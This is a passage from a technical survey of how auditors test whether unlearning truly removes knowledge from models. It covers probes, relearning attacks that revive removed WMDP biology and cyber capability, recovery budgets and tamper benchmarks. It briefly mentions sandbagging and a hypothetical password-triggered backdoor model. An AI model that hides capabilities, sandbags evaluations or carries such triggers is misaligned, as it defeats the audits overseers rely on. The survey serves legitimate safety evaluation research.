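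The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model trained only on the retain set. The last column is the sum of the two kinds of knowledge.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
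| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | – | 0.002 | – |

SimNPO and RMU look almost identical when judged by the model's outputs, but SimNPO left nearly twice as much residual knowledge as RMU. The methods ranked in the same order on Gemma and Qwen models. Goel and colleagues ran a separate test with ordinary linear probes and could still detect forget-set texts after every unlearning method they tried, on both TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark made from BBC news and Harry Potter material.

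The estimates seem rough. The sum in each row should equal $I(Y;B)$, which is the same for every row because it depends only on the original model, but the sums range from 0.63 to 0.89. Estimation error is probably too small to explain the gap between gradient ascent and RMU, but it could explain smaller differences.

Goel and colleagues then tried to bring back the forgotten material by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless examples and, separately, by removing a direction linked to refusal from its activations as it ran. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to attack. The correlation with attack success was 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing the direction, higher in every case than for a membership inference attack. These correlations would account for between a fifth and a half of the variation in success, so the audit is useful as a warning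 sign but can't replace the attacks.

A bigger limitation for capability removal is that $Y$ records whether a text was in the forget set, not whether the model can do anything with it. This label works well on TOFU because all the authors in the benchmark are invented in the same way. A model that was never trained on the forgotten authors can't pick them out, so the retrained model's score of 0.002 is expected. But any competent model can distinguish a virology paper from a recipe, even without dangerous knowledge, so membership in a forget set about viruses would stay easy to detect after perfect removal.

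Testing for the forget-set label can also fail a model that has lost all other information about the forgotten data. *One-Point Contraction* (Jung, Jung et al., 2025) proposes an unlearning method that moves the activations for all forgotten images towards a single point. If it worked perfectly, a probe could easily detect that an image belonged to the forget set but could extract nothing else about it. RMU similarly pushes activations towards a fixed vector, so its low residual score is rather surprising.

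Goel and colleagues use a Blackwell condition to justify their audit. The half worth keeping is that $U$ should not be sufficient for $B$, which means that unlearning destroyed something the original contained. The other half should be dropped because $B$ can still simulate $U$ after perfect removal.

Even this requirement is weak. Suppose the original representation $B$ always indicates whether a text was in the forget set, and the unlearned representation $U$ indicates this correctly 99% of the time. No garbling can turn 99% into 100%, so $U$ is not sufficient for $B$, and the model passes despite leaking almost all of the information. A better requirement is that someone with no information about $Y$ could simulate $U$ almost perfectly, which is a limit on Le Cam deficiency.

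### Undoing the unlearning

Jung and colleagues also tested how easily they could reverse other people's unlearning methods. Using a small set of images from outside the forget set, they fitted a single linear map from the unlearned model's activations to the original model's. They then applied this map to the unlearned model's activations on the forgotten images. Across 14 methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy on the forgotten images returned to within 5–15% of the original model's. Their own one-point method resisted the attack.

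The map was trained without any images from the forgotten class, so it can't have learned the class from examples. It requires access to the original model. An auditor working for the developer would have that access, but a thief who stole only the unlearned weights would not. The original model's last layer also contains information about the forgotten class, which could contribute to the recovery.

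*Suppression is not Deletion* studies a similar question in models that write code. Software libraries sometimes retire old functions, and developers want models to stop using them. The researchers applied four unlearning methods to models with about 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired functions from current ones as well as they could in the original model. A probe might do this from the functions' names alone if they appear in the input. More convincingly, a small amount of fine-tuning made the models write the retired functions again, in two model families and for two libraries.

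Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, put knowledge back instead of reading it out. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an image classifier, they found the features that mattered for one class, such as birds. Switching these off in the original model cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and barely affected the others. The researchers then changed the same features in each unlearned model:

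$$z_{\text{new}} = z_u + \alpha\,(z_o - z_u).$$

Here $z_o$ and $z_u$ are the values of a feature in the original and unlearned models for the same picture. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the original model's value, but the researchers used $\alpha = 10$. A model trained on random labels for birds went from recognising no birds to recognising all of them. Several of the other 11 methods gave similar results.

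Retraining also left the capability recoverable, which is harder to explain as suppression. The model was retrained on only the nine other classes of CIFAR-10, and it never answered "bird". After the researchers changed its features at one middle layer, it answered "bird" for 99.6% of the bird pictures. They point out that the model started from a network already trained on ImageNet-21K, a huge image collection. It had probably learned what birds look like from those images.

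The restoration method may also be responsible for the result. It takes information from a model that recognises birds and injects it at ten times the normal difference. Success shows that the later layers respond to this signal, but not that the retrained model's earlier layers could have produced it. Such strong activations might differ so much from those of the nine trained classes that the model chooses "bird" by elimination. Injecting equally strong features for something else would help check this.

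Measuring restored accuracy can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. EU-K, which resets and retrains a model's last few layers, was the only method with 0% restored accuracy at every layer on both datasets. Jang and colleagues call this effective deletion. But the retrained layers may be unable to use the old features, and the earlier layers could still contain everything a new probe would need to recover the knowledge.

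### When probes fall towards chance

Some unlearning methods defeat at least some probes. The method in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* repeatedly fits a probe during unlearning and trains the model to remove the difference that the probe relies on. The first version did this only for the last token of each text, and a new probe that averaged activations over all tokens still reached 91% at the third layer of Pythia-70M.

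When the researchers also trained against averaged activations, the new linear probe's accuracy fell to 55%, no better than an uninformative probe's after the correction for reversed answers. But the best non-linear classifier they tried in the middle layers still reached 79%, and accuracy at the last layer was 93%. A certificate for linear probes in the middle layers might have been accurate, but it would not have covered an attacker who used a different classifier or probed a later layer.

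Vanagas and colleagues found a case where probe accuracy fell along with the model's answer accuracy. Their system serves different users from one set of weights, using gates that switch off parts of some matrices for users who shouldn't have access to a subject such as biology. To find out whether the gates removed knowledge or only masked it, they measured how much further the model's accuracy fell than the probe's. For comparison, they built a pure mask by scrambling the four answer letters after the model finished computing. This lowers the score without changing the activations.

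On new questions, the gap was 13% as large as the pure mask's for biology, 7% for chemistry and $-5\%$ for cybersecurity. The probes had lost about as much as the answers had, so Vanagas and colleagues conclude that the gates remove knowledge, at least as measured by their linear probes. On the questions they had used to choose the gates, the figure for chemistry was 53%, which would have led them to the opposite conclusion about chemistry.

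Their result is weaker for two of the three subjects. With no gates on, the chemistry probe got only 34% of the questions right while the model got 48%, so the probe missed knowledge that the model could use. The cybersecurity gate didn't lower the model's accuracy on new questions in the first place.

### Doubts about probes

A probe trained on labelled examples may learn the task itself. Gao and colleagues removed one class from a CIFAR-10 model by training on random labels. The model then got 0% of that class right, but a linear probe on its activations got 92.5%, close to the 94.0% it got on the original model. The probe also got 77.4% on a model retrained without the class, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the class was retained. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the probe scored higher on the retrained model (85.2%) than on the original (75.0%). A network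 that has learned to recognise other objects produces activations that are useful for recognising new ones, and the probe can learn the missing class from its own labelled examples.

An obvious reply is to count only the probe's excess accuracy over a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) makes this comparison for seven unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. The probe recognised 45% of the forgotten class in the retrained model and 98% in the original. After POUR-P, a method designed to change representations, it still recognised 83%, which is good evidence of retained information. After another method, SCRUB, it recognised 46%, about the same as after retraining. But a second measure, which compares how two models arrange the same images relative to one another, still placed the SCRUB model much further from the retrained models than they were from each other. The retrained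 models' probe scores also differed between the two studies, at 45% and 77%, which suggests that the scores depend heavily on the details of training and probing. The comparison therefore has to use the same procedure for both models.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. Its model handles sequences built from known rules, some of which fine-tuning is supposed to delete. The researchers train the probe only on sequences that use the kept rules, then test it on sequences that use the deleted ones. The probe can therefore succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. This makes success much more convincing, but the probe would miss the same information if fine-tuning had moved it into a new form.

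A probe may also find something the model can't use. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* removed the direction its probe relied on from the activations at one layer of Pythia-70M. The memorisation signal there fell from 64 percentage points to 16, but the model recited the memorised texts almost as well as before, so it evidently didn't need that direction to recite them. A sign that a text was memorised is also much less useful to an attacker than the text itself.

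This criticism is fair for probes that detect membership or memorisation, but weaker for probes that recover the answer itself. An attacker with the weights doesn't have to use the model as its developer left it, so if a probe can produce the year of the stag party, it hardly matters whether the model's own last layer can.

The most serious problem is that activations may not contain everything the weights do. A probe measures only what the model computes for particular inputs, and some knowledge may appear only after a jailbreak or further training. For example, when a gate built by Vanagas and colleagues is on, the activations may contain little about biology, but switching the gate off restores the original model exactly. The researchers therefore limit their security claims to users who can send queries but can't access the weights.

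Supporters of probing can still say that removing information that probes can read seems to help against stronger attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a model to resist probes at several layers at once, then briefly retrained it on part of the forget set. Its score for reproducing forgotten news articles word for word rose from about 1 to 27, while models trained with five other unlearning methods reached between 40 and 79. The advantage was much smaller on questions about the articles' content, where the model scored 45 and the others scored between 50 and 57. Training against probes also makes them less useful for the audit, so the auditor needs probes that the developer hasn't seen.

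## The view that fine-tuning on other data must not revive the capability

Suppose a developer edits a model to forget the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year the arcade game Pac-Man came out. Someone then trains the model on only the Pac-Man date, and it also starts giving the correct year for the king, 1975. That year can't be inferred from the Pac-Man date, so the model's weights must have contained it. One correct date might be a lucky guess, but a hundred recovered dates would be hard to explain unless the weights had contained them.

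On this view, an auditor should certify that a capability was removed only if fine-tuning the model on other data doesn't bring it back. The auditor can run this test without knowing where or how the model stored a fact, and fine-tuning can recover an answer that a probe would miss.

The adversary is also realistic, because someone who wants to misuse a model probably knows part of the subject already and could train on that part to extract the rest. Someone who already has all the material has less need of the model. Revival can also happen by accident, since people fine-tune open models for many ordinary reasons.

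*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* adds that fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, so the test should be fairly robust to sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger count an answer $Y$ as removed only if the unlearned weights have no mutual information with it. With $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

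$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

They estimate this with their retraining attack, because nobody can calculate it for a language model. They unlearn a collection of independent facts, then split it at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$. The adversary gets the weights and the facts in $T$, and tries to recover the facts in $V$. Because the developer unlearned both sets in the same way, training on $T$ may undo whatever is hiding $V$.

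A developer who wants real removal should try to keep this quantity low:

$$\max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\big[\text{accuracy on } V \text{ after } \text{Attack}_T(U(\theta))\big].$$

The maximum covers every attack that uses only the weights and $T$, so it would make a good certificate, but it is impossible to check. Deeb and Roger tested one kind of attack, ordinary retraining on $T$, so a model that survives it could still fail against others.

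The experiments mainly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and four datasets, each divided into five groups of 157 questions. Four groups (628 questions) formed $T$ and the fifth formed $V$. One dataset asks for the years of major events in the 20th century. Another comes from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, and puts different subjects in $T$ and $V$. A third is a filtered version of WMDP, which kept 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions after removing those that test skills and those that overlap, such as two about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. The fourth is the dataset of invented names and random birth years.

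The researchers unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass by suppressing the facts in only one format. They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, at strengths that lowered the model's accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. For the attack, they tried six learning rates and up to six passes through $T$, and reported the highest accuracy on $V$.

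They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The original model is also trained on $T$, because practice with the questions might improve its score. For facts that Llama had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. On the dataset of historical events, retraining recovered much of the accuracy even when RMU was strong enough to lower the model's score on retained material to 25%, the same as guessing.

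The recovery rate counts lucky guesses, so low values overstate how much of the capability returned. The invented figures below assume four-option questions and an original model that scores 80% after training on $T$.

| Invented model | Accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$ | Recovery rate | Recovery after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearned, mostly suppressed | 72% | 90% | 85% |
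| Unlearned, mostly removed | 28% | 35% | 5% |
| Never learned the facts | 25% | 31% | 0% |

For the suppressed model, the recovery rate is 72/80, or 90%. Subtracting the 25% that guessing would give leaves (72 − 25)/(80 − 25), or about 85%. The correction makes little difference here, but it lowers a recovery rate of 35% to about 5%. If all four options are equally likely to be correct, an accuracy of 72% also means that the weights and $T$ together contain, on average, at least 0.7 of a possible 2 bits of information about each answer.

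### Facts added by fine-tuning

The invented birthdays gave a very different result. They could not have been in Llama's pretraining data, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on them and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, which could be close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easier to reverse. If so, tests on facts that researchers added themselves, as in TOFU, may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

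The birthdays allow a useful control. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on $T$, and its best score on $V$ was 31.2%. That is only slightly above chance, and choosing the best of many settings could explain the difference. They couldn't run this control on the pretraining facts without a model that lacked them, so training on $T$ might have raised those scores in another way, for example by teaching the model how the correct options in a dataset tend to differ from the wrong ones. This seems very unlikely to account for most of an 88% recovery.

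But a small flaw in the data can change the result. An early version of the birthday dataset listed a few names twice, with different birthdays. On that version, retraining after unlearning recovered the birthdays. When the researchers replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after GradDiff and wrong-answer training disappeared.

They also checked whether the attack could recover facts they knew were still there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The model had to keep answering questions about other invented people, so it couldn't just refuse to discuss birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the held-out ones to 83%.

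### Training only on retained data

An attacker might not have any of the forgotten facts to train on. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), tested fine-tuning on the retain set alone, using image classifiers small enough that they could also train a reference model from scratch without the forget set. In one experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of airplanes from CIFAR-10. The reference model classified about half of these correctly because it had been trained on thousands of other airplanes. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on the forget set to about the same level. After more training on the retain set, the accuracy of some unlearned models rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the reference model stayed at about 50%.

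The reference model trained on the same retained airplanes and didn't get better at recognising the forgotten ones. This is evidence that the retained airplanes didn't teach the classifier to recognise them either. The comparison works only for unusual pictures, because a reference model already recognises nearly all of the typical ones, leaving no gap to measure. The recovery was a little weaker when the researchers fine-tuned on new pictures instead of ones from the original training data.

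Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models with TOFU in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They measured extraction strength, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a model can complete more of a forgotten answer without help. The table shows results for two sizes of Llama 3.2, before and after training only on retained data.

| Model | 1 billion, before | 1 billion, after | 3 billion, before | 3 billion, after |
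|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.120 | 0.331 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.108 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.054 | 0.123 |

The reference models hardly changed, so most of the recovery in the models trained with gradient ascent must have come from what they had kept. RMU did worst on the smaller model but fairly well on the larger one.

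Siddiqui and colleagues found that image models resisted recovery better when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original ones, though the most resistant models also tended to be less accurate. Measuring this distance would take less compute than running the attack, but it seems to be a poor guide in language models. Chen and colleagues point out that random damage also moves the weights a long way. When they trained language models on forgotten and retained data together, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was only −0.36, compared with −0.78 for their own measure of whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten material.

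### Which data bring knowledge back

Researchers call it benign relearning when harmless training data revive forgotten knowledge. In one early example, a model that had forgotten a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. The obvious explanation is that the descriptions were about the same subject. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark, supports this explanation, reporting stronger recovery from texts that overlap more with the forgotten material.

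In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that the sets of training text in this comparison differed in size, so some models had received more training steps than others. When they gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin placeholder text, worked about as well as passages about Harry. That text can't have taught the model anything about Harry Potter. But the score measured how closely the wording matched the original model's answers, so some of the increase could reflect a return to normal phrasing.

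Their main experiment gives clearer evidence that sentence structure matters more than topic. A Llama 2 model had to forget ten of TOFU's fictional authors, and was tested on whether it could give their full names from details such as place and date of birth. One set of training data contained other questions about the same authors, while the other contained questions about different authors' full names, in nearly the same words as the test.

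After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors revived none of the names, even though the questions contained them, but fine-tuning on similarly worded questions about other people revived the names after a few updates. A reference model trained without the ten authors recovered no names from either set. The similarly worded questions were also better at reviving the names after NPO and SCRUB.

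Yoon and colleagues think this happened because unlearning mostly suppressed the standard phrases in the answers, such as "The full name of the author is", and had less effect on the names. Training on other people's names restored the phrases, and the forgotten names came back with them. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, to break up the pattern, the same attack no longer revived any names after 50 unlearning steps. They had designed this defence against that attack, so an auditor should also try other attacks.

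An auditor who chose training data only by topic could have passed the model that failed on similarly worded questions. But topic can matter for other unlearning methods. Dang and colleagues, who used methods related to RMU, found that training on a few texts related to the forgotten material restored it completely, while training on unrelated texts did not. Training on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology texts presumably don't teach.

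The two results may have a common explanation. RMU and similar methods change how a model processes text that looks hazardous, so fine-tuning on any hazardous-looking text might undo the change. Gradient ascent makes particular sequences of words less likely, so fine-tuning on similar sequences might be the best way to reverse it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible mathematical account of benign relearning after gradient ascent and NPO, but according to the paper, this account doesn't apply to methods like RMU.

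### Layered Unlearning

If one shared mechanism suppresses all the forgotten facts, training on a few of them can switch it off for the rest. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, tried to prevent this by creating several mechanisms. They split the forget set into three parts, A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while it is still trained on B and C, then unlearns A and B while it is still trained on C, and finally unlearns all three. Training on C should then undo only the last stage, leaving A suppressed by the earlier two.

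The table shows how accurately Zephyr-7B answered WMDP questions after an attacker retrained it on another part of the forget set. The attacker used either multiple-choice questions or plain text on the same material.

| Trained on | Tested on | RMU, multiple choice | RMU, plain text | Layered RMU, multiple choice | Layered RMU, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
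| B | A | 41% | 48% | 31% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 49% | 50% | 54% |

An auditor who trained the layered model on multiple-choice questions from C would have seen a score of 26% on A, almost exactly chance, and might have concluded that A had been removed. Training on plain text from C instead raised the score to 36%. Training on A in either format revived C, as one would expect if the layers protect only the parts that the model forgot earlier.

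Plain text can cover more than the questions do, so it could have taught the model some of the tested answers. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because plain text had little or no advantage on models unlearned with SimNPO. Plain text also isn't always the stronger attack. Deeb and Roger got their best recovery from multiple-choice questions when they trained the model on the question, the letter and the answer together, so an auditor should try both plain text and multiple-choice questions.

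How an auditor splits the facts matters just as much. A random split like Deeb and Roger's would normally put some facts from A, B and C in the training set. If Qian and colleagues are right about how layering works, training on those facts should undo all three stages at once. Layering would then help mostly against an attacker who has facts from only the later parts.

### When recovery is misleading

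Recovering a capability is good evidence that the model had retained it only if the training data couldn't have supplied the answer. This is hard to ensure when facts predict one another. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and other things. Models of these graphs learn to rank links by likelihood, so even a model retrained without a deleted link can partly recover it from the links around it.

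To allow for this, they give the unlearned model and the reference model the same further training and measure

$$\text{leakage} = (\text{rise in the unlearned model}) - (\text{rise in the reference model}).$$

Both rises are in a score for how highly the model ranks the deleted facts. Two recent unlearning methods leaked on both graphs and all three types of model tested. For GraphDPO, the worst-case leakage on one graph was 76% of the gap between the original and reference models' scores on the deleted facts. The further training contained none of those facts. It repaired the damage unlearning had done to other facts about the same people and places, and this moved the model back towards its original state.

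Comparing how much scores rise can exaggerate retention if unlearning pushes a model's score below the reference model's. If the unlearned model goes from 5% to 20% and the reference model from 15% to 20%, the formula gives a leakage of 10 points, although both models end up with the same score. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the final scores.

A reader of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* worried that removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap so specific that a little Harry Potter text would let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that an attacker might also be able to exploit the gap. For example, if someone had replaced every fact with its opposite, the attacker could reverse the answers.

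The split into $T$ and $V$ largely addresses this worry. If the hole only made Harry Potter facts easier to learn, training on some of them wouldn't teach the model other, independent ones. If the model recovered those too, the hole's shape must have contained information about them.

### Knowledge that fine-tuning fails to revive

Fine-tuning on other data sometimes fails to revive a capability even though the knowledge is still there. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in two-layer networks, whose weights people can read directly. Each network learned to detect several combinations of inputs, and the researchers then made it forget one.

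After gradient ascent, the networks no longer detected the forgotten combination, but the weights that encoded it were almost unchanged. Within the 60 passes allowed, training on the other combinations revived detection in only 46% of runs. In the rest, an auditor would have seen no recovery even though the knowledge was still almost intact. Training on the forgotten combination itself revived detection in every run, usually within about seven passes.

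The attack worked better for distinguishing between unlearning methods. A new network trained instead to copy the original on everything except the forgotten combination had completely different weights, and training it on other combinations never revived the missing one.

Chen and colleagues suggest that some attacks fail because the update to a weight is proportional to the activation that feeds into it. If a weight receives a strong signal only when the model processes forgotten material, training on retained text will barely change it, and any edit to that weight will survive. This might explain why RMU looked effective on their 3-billion-parameter model, where training on retained data raised extraction strength only to 0.123. Adding the forgotten material to the training data raised extraction strength to 0.755, while the reference model reached only 0.082 after the same training. The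 model had evidently kept a great deal of the material that training on retained data didn't recover.

A developer could also defeat the test by hiding each fact in a different way, and Deeb and Roger expect that retraining on $T$ might then fail to bring back $V$. In the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger describes a worse case. A model could resist fine-tuning and give hazardous answers only when a prompt contains a secret password. The information would still be in the weights, but the test would not detect it. Roger doubts that anyone can make a model resist fine-tuning by a well-resourced attacker with full access.

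The test is also much easier to apply to facts than to skills. Deeb and Roger say that it doesn't cover abilities such as coding, because practice on some programming tasks naturally helps with others. Roger argues that many skills depend on facts, such as Python's syntax, that a developer could remove and test separately. Testing those facts would cover part of a skill. But someone certifying that a model can no longer write malware would still have to train it on ordinary programming and check whether its malware improved more than a reference model's.

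## The view that the cost of relearning should be the measure

The ability to write malware is hard to divide into independent facts, but an auditor can still measure how much training a model needs before it writes working malware. Supporters of relearning tests would measure every capability this way. They let the adversary train the model on the target material itself and measure how much training it takes to recover the capability.

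The case for this view is strongest for published weights. Anyone with enough text and computing power can teach a model virology, so a certifier can't honestly promise that the capability will never come back, only state how much work it would take to restore it. An adversary who trains the model on the removed material also misses less suppressed capability than one who trains it on other material, as Kodama and colleagues showed in small networks.

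### Recovery time and recovery budgets

Recovery time is the first training step at which a stated attack brings the model to a stated level of performance. Rosati and colleagues write it as

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{A}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates of attack $A$, and $L$ is the model's error on the attacker's data. The average is over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the examples. If the error never falls to $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite. An auditor can also record the first step at which benchmark accuracy passes, say, 60%.

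A robust bound has to hold for the fastest attack in a stated family. If an auditor's best attack takes 500 steps, the fastest attack in the family takes at most 500 and could take far fewer.

The family also needs a recovery budget, which has to fix at least six things:

- the data, including whether the attacker has the forgotten texts themselves
- the number of training steps
- the optimiser, which is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes to its weights
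- how many learning rates the attacker may try
- which parameters the attacker trains: all of the weights, or only a small set of added ones called an adapter
- any preprocessing, meaning changes to the model before training starts, which use no training steps and so need a cost of their own

The choice of training data and the number of passes through it can both change the result of a relearning test. Chen and colleagues found that training on forgotten and retained examples together brought back far more of the forgotten material than training on paraphrases of the forgotten examples. In the same tests, extraction strength for the most resistant unlearning method was 0.12 after one pass. After ten passes it was 0.75, compared with 0.37 for the reference model.

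The learning rate matters even more. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran relearning attacks on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and counted the steps each version needed to pass 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The table shows some of their averages. The TAR method trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

| Model | Starting accuracy | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | Rate $10^{-5}$ | Rate $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
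|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | not within 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

An auditor who tried only the lowest learning rate would have seen all three edited models go 510 steps without reaching 60%. At thirty times that rate, the RMU model reached it in 23 steps. The original model also had to learn new material to get from 48% to 60%, so part of each step count reflects new learning.

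The models rank in the same order at the three higher rates, which lends some support to using a single budget just to compare methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this, giving every model five passes through 50 documents at a low learning rate. It accepts that a stronger attack would recover more from all of them, and draws conclusions only about their ranking.

The attack should also leave the model usable. When Yong and colleagues retrained image classifiers on five forgotten pictures, the SCRUB model recognised the forgotten class again within four or five passes, but its accuracy on everything else was 0%, so an attacker would have little use for it.

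### What 100 steps means

Suppose an unlearned model needs 100 steps to reach a set score in virology. The invented figures below show why this number means little by itself.

| Steps the reference model needs | Steps the unlearned model needs | Steps the attacker saves |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |

In the first case, the attacker gains almost nothing by starting from the unlearned model instead of one that was never trained on virology, which is good evidence of removal. In the second, the attacker does only 5% of the work, so the unlearned model probably retained much of its virology knowledge.

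However, the first developer may have more reason to worry about publishing the weights. If 110 steps take ten minutes, even perfect removal gives only ten minutes of protection. A developer needs both the comparison with the reference model, as evidence of removal, and the total amount of training needed to relearn the capability, as evidence of safety.

Differences in starting scores can also distort comparisons, because a model that starts at 40% has less to recover than one that starts at 25%. To avoid this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves each model at every stage of unlearning and compares versions with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. *Where, What, and How to Forget* similarly starts all its models at about 40%.

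### Training without the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch to measure how long a model takes to learn a subject that its developers kept out of its training data. Their filtered models did not go through unlearning, so they are close to being reference models.

A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and a keyword search flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. In the two-stage version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final training stage. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. Each model had 6.9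 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with or without filtering.

Always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering had no noticeable effect on their general knowledge.

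The researchers then trained the models on the WMDP papers for about 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. They did this twice changing all the weights and twice using adapters. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best existing safeguards that developers add after training. The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking had done about as well as filtering. But even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

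The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. This is plausible for the first attacker, but others can copy a dataset once someone has assembled it. The measured resistance may also depend on how the attack was set up, since Rosati and colleagues later nearly eliminated the filtered model's advantage by rescaling some of its weights without changing its outputs.

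A model that relearns slowly can still use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that someone without expertise could answer easily after reading a paper's abstract. Models trained on filtered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract. They point out that an attacker who can find the right text could also read it without the model's help. But recovering any fact that fits in a prompt may take no training, so anyone setting a recovery budget should also specify what the attacker may put in the prompt.

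### A standard attacker

Developers of defences usually choose the attacks they report. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of this research which found that developers often claimed their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best resisted only several hundred.

The TamperBench benchmark tests every model against the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models, using an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They reported the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge. Without this limit, the search could choose settings that severely damaged the model's general ability, as when one model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

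This design fixes the attacker's budget and measures how much harmful behaviour returns, rather than how long recovery takes. The main experiments test whether models refuse harmful requests, so they are not evidence about removing knowledge, though the software can test that too. On a scale where 1 is the most harmful, every model scored 0.74 or higher under at least one attack. Smaller models tended to score lower, mostly because they gave worse answers, since they refused about as often as larger ones.

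Hossain and colleagues also show that a defence can work against a limited attack but fail against a stronger one. They tuned a defence called Booster to protect Qwen3-8B from an attacker with at most 64 steps and training data that were only 2% harmful. Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every defence they tuned this way.

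### Ten examples, 25 or 50

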